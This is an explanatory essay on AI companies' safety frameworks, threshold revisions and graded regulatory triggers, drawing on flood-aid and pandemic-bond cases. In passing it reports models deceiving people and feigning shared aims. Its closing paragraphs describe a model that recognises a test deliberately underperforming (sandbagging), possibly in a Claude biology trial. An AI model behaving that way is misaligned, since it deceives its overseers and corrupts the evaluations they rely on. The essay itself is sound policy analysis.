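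Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on harm it expected the promise to cause later.

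The new policy contains a conditional pause. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead. The company also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals it does not consider hard commitments, and reports every three to six months on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months ahead of schedule.

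### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic revised two important thresholds again over the following months. The table compares version 3.0 with the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and, according to Anthropic, was still in force in early December.

| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support to cause far more damage than COVID-19 | Can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to cause damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
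| Automated AI research | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

The new weapons threshold covers smaller disasters than the old one but seems to require a more capable model. The research threshold now requires less evidence in one respect, because an expectation is enough and automation need only be a plausible cause. But progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, which could make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on both changes.

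On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

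Anthropic declared a threshold crossed before any model had been shown to cross it, as advocates of early action want. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company said it had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The consequences of crossing the threshold were milder than they would once have been. Version 3.4 of the policy calls for measures such as monitoring all of Anthropic's internal AI development and stronger protection against well-funded thieves, but it does not require a pause unless Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals. The company can still choose to delay, as it did with the training of its next model at the end of November.

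### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four risk levels. The company could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to High and Critical and added a clause that lets it relax its requirements in response to a rival. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival.

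Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named critical capabilities but left the company to choose safeguards case by case. If a model came close to one of these capabilities before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests, as Karnofsky quotes it. Development could therefore continue even if a model reached a threshold early. In February 2025 the company recommended security levels for particular capabilities, but said its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

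### Companies as their own judges

Developers run most of the tests, interpret the results and decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may be true, but the rule does not bind Anthropic tightly if the company can change it after breaking it. Outsiders know about the missed deadline only because Anthropic disclosed it.

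Outside review could help. METR reviewed a trial risk report on Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) published the report with METR's comments. Under version 3.4 of the policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them. Anthropic must arrange a review if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A review requested by the trust may be private. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision, so a critical review could arrive after the company has acted.

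### Rivals who do not follow

Karnofsky anticipated that less careful developers might overtake those who kept their commitments, and suggested an escape clause for that case. Under the early version that Painter describes, a company that continued because the world was already too dangerous should tell the authorities, call for government intervention, and be open with its employees and the public about how high the risk was.

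Anthropic kept some of this. If it relies heavily on competitors' behaviour to justify continuing, its board and the trust must approve the risk report, which must describe the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. But every developer can point to the others, so all may continue even if they agree that the danger is high. GovAI worries that rivals will weaken their own policies in response, though it also sees merit in companies being honest about their constraints. That honesty helps governments, which might otherwise have relied on a promise that Anthropic no longer thought it could keep.

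Karnofsky (2024) wrote that voluntary commitments alone would probably not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would have to follow. Anthropic's chief executive seems to agree, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary measures.

### Holding companies to old thresholds

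A company can keep every commitment and never pause if it redefines each threshold as its models approach it. Some critics have therefore proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which companies would act as if they had set their thresholds several years ago. In 2020, a cautious person might have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the critics argue that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They think it matters little whether a model has met a threshold's exact wording, because a model should be restricted once it looks potentially dangerous.

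This proposal protects against people getting used to warning signs, but old thresholds can be wrong. Someone writing in 2020 might have assumed that any AI able to deceive people would also be powerful enough to do great harm. Researchers have since seen deception in models too weak to do such harm, so insisting on a threshold based on the old assumption would mean ignoring what they learned.

A revision is better judged by whether the company announced it, with reasons, before it knew that the old threshold would be inconvenient. Anthropic's change to its security standard does badly on this test because it came a week before the launch of Opus 4. The February 2026 rewrite also does badly, because it came two weeks after the company said that automated research was becoming hard to rule out. The July wording does better because Anthropic did not declare that threshold crossed until four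 months later.

Defenders of if-then commitments reply that a pause in 2023 would have lost valuable safety research and prevented very little risk. They also argue that governments have shown little interest in slowing AI by any means, so the commitments' failure to bring about a pause doesn't show that another approach would have worked. They credit the commitments with establishing the habit of testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards. GovAI considers the companies' frameworks a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

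The critics answer that this effort should have gone into direct limits, such as making developers liable for harm or restricting new data centres. They add, mostly correctly, that no government has worked out how to make a dangerous test result trigger a legal duty. The duties in the American laws depend on computing power, not test results. The EU comes closer, because the Commission can order that a risk be reduced based on its own tests, but it has not yet done so.

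## Triggers that work on partial evidence

When a company has one set of safeguards for each tripwire and cannot tell whether a model has reached a given tripwire, it must apply all of that tripwire's safeguards or none. A regulator whose only serious power is to ban a product faces the same kind of choice. A **graded trigger** is a rule that matches stronger measures to stronger evidence, starting with measures that impose little burden and can be reversed. It lets officials respond to a weak signal without treating it as proof.

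### Working out the steps

Suppose a regulator hears that an AI model already on sale may be able to disable power grids. If this is true and nobody responds, the loss will be 100. The regulator can choose one of three measures. Extra monitoring costs 0.1 and would avert 10 of the loss. Limiting the model to vetted customers costs 2 and would avert 40. Suspending the model costs 10 and would avert all 100.

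The average cost of each choice is its price plus the credence times the loss that remains if the risk is real. At a credence of 10%, for example, vetting customers costs 2 plus 10% of 60, or 8. The table shows the cheapest choice at each credence in bold.

| Credence | Do nothing | Monitoring | Vetted customers only | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.5** | 0.55 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 3% | 3 | **2.8** | 3.8 | 10 |
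| 10% | 10 | 9.1 | **8** | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 18.1 | 14 | **10** |

Monitoring becomes the best choice at a credence of 1%, vetting at about 6% and suspension at about 13%. Each threshold is the extra cost of the stronger measure divided by the extra loss it averts. Suspension costs 8 more than vetting and averts 60 more in losses, so its threshold is 8/60, or about 13%. The basic break-even rule compares suspension only with doing nothing and gives 10%, which is too low when a cheaper measure is available.

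A regulator with these options can respond to rumours that would not justify a suspension. In the earlier example, one rumour raised a credence from 2% to 9%, and a second, independent one raised it to 34%. The regulator would start with monitoring, begin vetting customers after the first rumour and suspend the model after the second. If suspension were the only option, the regulator would do nothing until the second rumour.

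The cheap measures are worthwhile only if they avert enough of the loss. If monitoring averted only 0.5 of the loss, it would not be worth its cost until the credence reached 20%, by which point the regulator should already have suspended the model. Moving up in stages can also waste money. If the 2 spent on vetting is lost when the regulator suspends the model, suspension is worthwhile only above a credence of about 17%.

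### Which signals count

Whoever writes a rule has to decide in advance which signals can trigger it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident calls for coordinated international action, an international alert that shares information or offers help, or no international response. Three kinds of event lead straight to coordinated action even if there is no known harm: a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, a model's weights leaving the developer's control, and the developer losing control of the model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

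The framework also combines weak signals that share a cause, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. In one test case, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might count as moderate harm on its own, but Gomez and colleagues judged the pattern severe.

The framework's designers applied its criteria to ten incidents. Five led to coordinated action, two to an alert and three to no response. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. The framework's first step is to determine whether AI was a cause, so it still required confirmation at the outset. This judgment allows for degrees of confidence, so the designers could send doubtful cases to the alert level instead of dropping them.

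Some harms have no single event to report. OpenAI has said that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to an abnormal rise in the rate, as banks do with fraud. They admit that this needs agreed definitions and a long run of data, most of which only the developers have.

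### Who judges and what each level requires

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how staff should raise alarms in a hypothetical US government AGI project. She would set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the one for pausing work, so that leaders hear of a danger while they still have time to prepare. Urgent reports would go through a channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In CRITIC's first year, the time this intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

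She would give the main decisions to a board of technical experts with binding legal authority, and separate the people who estimate risks from those who manage them. A staff member who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous and have someone else argue their case. These are proposals for an organisation that does not exist, but an AI company or regulator could adopt most of them.

Each level of a graded trigger should specify a measure, the person who orders it and a deadline. An instruction to "increase monitoring" lets a company decide what that means. An order to keep complete logs, send a weekly summary and report within a day any attempt to enter a power company's network is much harder to evade.

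### Checking a claim that cannot be published

When publishing the evidence for a danger would help attackers, a confidential panel of experts can examine it and publish only its verdict and advice. Suppose a panel confirms 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of false claims. If a regulator thinks a danger is 9% likely to be real before the panel reports, a positive verdict raises that to about 47% and a negative one lowers it to about 1%. In the power grid example, the regulator would suspend the model after a positive verdict or return to monitoring after a negative one, without seeing the evidence.

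CIRG, a review group of cryptographers serving in a personal capacity, worked partly this way when it assessed Anthropic's lattice results. Alongside its verdict, it advised organisations to use the highest security level each application could support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. An organisation could follow this advice without understanding the attack. Anthropic had followed a less formal version of the same process that summer for an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. It sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and consulted academics, government and industry before publishing.

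In both cases Anthropic chose what to submit and whom to ask. A less honest company could show a panel only its harmless findings, or pick experts likely to agree with it. A public body would reduce this risk by appointing the members in advance, requiring developers to submit certain kinds of findings, and letting the panel ask for more. CIRG has also urged AI companies to share which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them. This would be useful because a long, failed attempt to break a system is evidence that it is sound.

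A panel can reveal secrets without publishing any evidence. If experts meet only in a crisis, the meeting starts rumours, so a standing panel that meets every month, whether or not it has a case, would reveal less. A panel's advice can also show attackers where to look, so it may have to tell people to abandon all elliptic curves when only one is weak, which makes more work.

### Expiry and reversal

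A measure based on weak evidence should lapse unless someone renews it for a good reason. How long it should last depends on how quickly investigators would find more evidence if the danger were real. Suppose the regulator suspends the model at a credence of 20% that the danger is real, and that if it is, investigators have a 50% chance of finding more evidence every three months. If they find nothing, the credence falls to 11% after three months and to about 6% after six. The regulator should then replace the suspension with vetting after three months and with monitoring after six. It could write these dates into the original order.

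This schedule makes sense only if someone is investigating. Otherwise, a lack of new findings is not evidence and the credence should stay at 20%, so the order should specify who will investigate and who will pay. The measure may also hide the danger. A suspended model causes no incidents, so the regulator learns nothing from their absence, much as the quiet after Israel reinforced the Gaza border in September 2023 did not show that Hamas had given up. Investigators would have to test the suspended model in a closed environment.

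The order should also name who can lift the measure and on what evidence. If the regulator suspends a model whenever its credence rises above 13% and restores the model whenever it falls below that, small changes of opinion could switch the model on and off. Restoring the model only below 10% would prevent this, but in the example it would lengthen the suspension from three months to six. For the most dangerous steps, such as the next stage of training, Hastings-Woodhouse would require a positive argument that it is safe to continue, so the passage of time would not be enough.

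### Cash before a flood

Aid agencies already use forecasts as triggers, though aid usually arrives after officials have seen the damage from a disaster. In 2019, cash from a UN emergency fund reached families in Bangladesh 100 days after the flood peak. For 2020, the UN agreed in advance on a plan, a source of money and the forecast that would trigger aid.

The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, used two triggers to respond to flooding on the Jamuna River. The first was met on 4 July, when forecasts gave a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would pass a level expected once in five years. The agency then began telephoning poor households to check their details. The second trigger, a water level 0.85 metres above the official danger level, released the money on 11 July. The agency sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food, to each of 23,434 households. More than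 half got it on 14 July, and on average the money came seven days before the local flood peak. The preparatory calls cost little and made the rapid payments possible.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) studied the results in *The Importance of Being Early*. There was no time for a randomised trial. The agency could pay only people with an active account at one mobile money company, bKash, so the researchers compared 6,803 households selected for payment with 2,235 from the same lists and areas that had no working account. Interviewers telephoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks later.

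About 59% of the households sent money had done something to prepare for the flood, compared with 53% of those without the transfer. Recipients were also 23% more likely to have moved their livestock to safety. In about 84% of recipient households, children had eaten at least three meals the day before the interview, compared with 80% of households without the transfer. Average life satisfaction was 2.4 out of 10 among recipients and 2.0 among the others. In a later survey of some of the households, 29% of those without the transfer recalled going a whole day without food during the flood, and recipients were 62% less likely to have done so. The transfer had no clear effect on adults' diets or on borrowing.

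The two groups may have differed in ways the study could not measure. Recipients were slightly better educated, and the study had no data on income before the flood. Pople and colleagues also compared early cash mainly with no cash, so their main results cannot show how much less the same money would have helped in October. They could not tell whether families prepared because they had money or because its arrival warned them of the flood. Still, recipients were better off before the usual aid would have arrived.

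Floods suit this method unusually well because a gauge measures the river, forecasters have decades of records, and a false alarm would still have given very poor people enough money for two weeks' food. Most AI dangers have no comparable gauge, and restricting a harmless model usually helps nobody.

### Money after a pandemic

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a much stricter trigger. The bank sold them in 2017 to pay for fighting outbreaks in poor countries. Investors received interest but would lose money if an outbreak met certain conditions. According to the Center for Global Development, the brochure promised payment "within days of an outbreak".

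The payout conditions for pandemic bonds made early payment impossible. *Pandemic bonds* (2021), from the UK Government Actuary's Department, explains that for a coronavirus, 12 weeks had to pass, with more than 250 cases and at least 250 deaths in developing countries. The disease had to reach at least two countries, with at least 20 deaths. At least 20% of cases had to be confirmed, and cases in developing countries had to be growing at an increasing rate.

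Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* gives the official start of the COVID-19 outbreak as 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on 24 March 2020. On 9 April AIR Worldwide, the company that judged the conditions, found that cases in the eligible countries were not growing fast enough. By the time Gulf Times reported this, more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. On 16 April AIR found that the outbreak had met every condition. The first $63 million arrived on 24 April, according to the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*, and the bank divided the full $195.84 million among more than 60 countries on 27 April.

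The World Bank argued that this was early for the countries concerned. When the outbreak met the conditions, the world's poorest countries had 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the reported total, according to the bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). But countries that do little testing report few cases, and by 24 April their count was 35,195. Donors did not lose money overall, since they had paid $107.2 million in premiums and the payout was $195 million (World Bank, 2020). However, the money came too late to contain the outbreak, which had been the main purpose of paying quickly.

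An earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had exposed the same fault. Artemis reported that by December 2018 there had been enough deaths for a partial payment, but investors kept their money because the disease had not spread enough across borders.

Strict conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks and from arguments over what counted. But the conditions measured the harm itself, and an outbreak had to meet all of them. If a serious outbreak had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five conditions in time, it would meet all five only about a third of the time. Graded conditions could have released a small sum when a dangerous virus first crossed a border and the rest as deaths rose, though investors would probably have wanted higher premiums.

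### Planning without a prediction

Both schemes were for dangers people already understood, whereas adaptive planning is for when nobody can say which danger will come. Planners choose first steps that would be useful in many possible futures. They then agree on signposts, which are observations that would lead them to change the plan, and decide how they would respond to each.

A coastal town that does not know how fast the sea will rise can build a sea wall on foundations strong enough for a taller one, measure the sea each year, and decide now what sea level will trigger work to raise the wall. If the work takes ten years and the sea could rise by two centimetres a year, it must start while the water is still at least 20 centimetres below the danger level. With a trigger set at the danger level itself, the taller wall would be finished ten years too late, even if work began immediately.

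*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should plan for AI in this way, instead of following the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and harm and preparing for those ranked highest. Influenza, for example, topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spread widely through people without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year, which can exclude unfamiliar dangers from AI.

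One method starts with 28 imagined crises involving loss of control, concentration of power, biology or cyberattacks, chosen to be as different as possible regardless of how likely they are. The next step is to list 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing a model already in use, and check whether each would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

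In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 abilities and judged that governments would usually need to prepare all but one in advance. Getting institutions to work together, at home and abroad, ranked near the top under almost every strategy they considered, so a government could start there before agreeing on how likely each danger is. Some loss-of-control crises required 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitutes, so a government with most of them might still fail.

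The researchers rated each ability themselves, at most twice, and say they consider the results tentative. They also acknowledge that the method "does not specify triggers". A government can use it to decide what to have ready, but not to decide which signal should prompt an expensive investment.

### Common thresholds for AI companies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing triggers. AI companies define dangerous capabilities differently and often use private tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare the companies. The paper proposes minimum thresholds that every company would share, and each could set stricter ones.

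For cyberattacks, the proposed threshold uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. An AI company would have to add safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at least some of the time, with a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. No model did this before 2026. That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos in 6 of 10. OpenAI applied safeguards under the cyber threshold in its policy. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, but the company still held Mythos back from general release.

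To avoid relying on one lucky result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical range for the success rate to be above zero. But under their method a single success meets this requirement, so it adds no protection. Tests can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, but only a 4% chance of failing thirty times in a row.

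They also estimate the harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. By their estimate, unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos would add about $68 billion of damage a year. Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the unrestricted level to bring the added damage below $1 billion a year. The threshold does not depend on this estimate, which they present as an illustration because many of the inputs are their own guesses and the total ignores AI's help to defenders.

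They found no usable threshold for biological weapons. They wanted a test that covers every stage of making and releasing a weapon, that several companies accept, and that models do not already pass easily, but no such test exists. They suggest that a future threshold could measure, for example, whether AI help with obtaining, preparing or releasing the agent doubles an attacker's chance of success. Experts would first have to estimate how much AI helps at each of these stages.

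One proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. Anthropic's April policy used twice the earlier rate, measured over a year. Both amount to an extra year's worth of progress, since three months at five times the rate produces 15 months' worth and a year at twice the rate produces 24. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos. This was about 2.7 times the earlier rate, so Mythos did not cross the fivefold threshold.

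That earlier rate came from just two models. The measure also shows only how fast a company improved before it had the new model to help. When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own research threshold, it relied partly on expected progress, which this test would not count. Outsiders could check some of the proposed thresholds now, but no existing body could force companies to obey them.

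### How the designs could fail

A rival could plant a rumour to get a competitor's model suspended. In the earlier example, a rumour that circulated in half of real cases and a tenth of false ones had a likelihood ratio of 5. If rivals planted such rumours in a third of all cases, the ratio would fall to about 1.7, and the rumour would raise a credence of 2% to only about 3%. A regulator that allowed for this would keep monitoring the model rather than suspend it, but it would also discount honest warnings. Letting informants identify themselves confidentially to the panel would help it tell honest warnings from planted rumours, as would penalties for deliberate lies. A regulator could also require independent evidence before any costly step. Nobody knows how often AI companies would plant rumours, because no regulator yet suspends models based on tips.

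Frequent false alarms are harder to avoid, because a good graded trigger produces many of them at its lowest level. The orders can still be worthwhile. If the regulator orders monitoring 100 times at a credence of 2%, the orders cost 10 in total and avert about 20 in harm. Announcing the expected rate of false alarms in advance would make the orders easier to defend and let the public check the regulator's judgment. If none of the first 300 cases turned out to be real, the 2% estimates were almost certainly too high. Building such a record for AI would take years, and companies might stop taking the orders seriously before then.

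An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a temporary measure, but they can still renew it. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Requiring fresh evidence, judged by people who did not impose the measure, would make automatic renewal harder. This requirement could also reward a company for hiding evidence until the measure expires, so the countdown should pause whenever the company fails to answer a request for information. The EU has not yet restricted a model under its AI Act, so it is unclear how readily the Commission would lift a restriction.

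Developers could also learn to stay just below a threshold. Suppose a company's new model scores 25 points higher than the one it released 100 days earlier. That is 5.6 times the earlier rate of progress, which crosses the proposed research threshold. If the company waits another two weeks to release the model, the figure falls to 4.9 and the model stays below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues note this weakness and suggest that outside auditors might have to measure models before release. They would also calculate the earlier rate from a fixed period, because otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising the rate that new models are compared against.

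Fixing the computing budget for the cyberattack test stops a company from choosing one so small that its model fails. But real attackers can use more computing power, and models have kept improving on this test as the budget grew. Auditors could add secret tests and try larger budgets, but a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. Anterola and colleagues suspect this may have affected at least one trial of how much AI helps with biology, in which a newer Claude model appeared slightly less helpful than the one before it.
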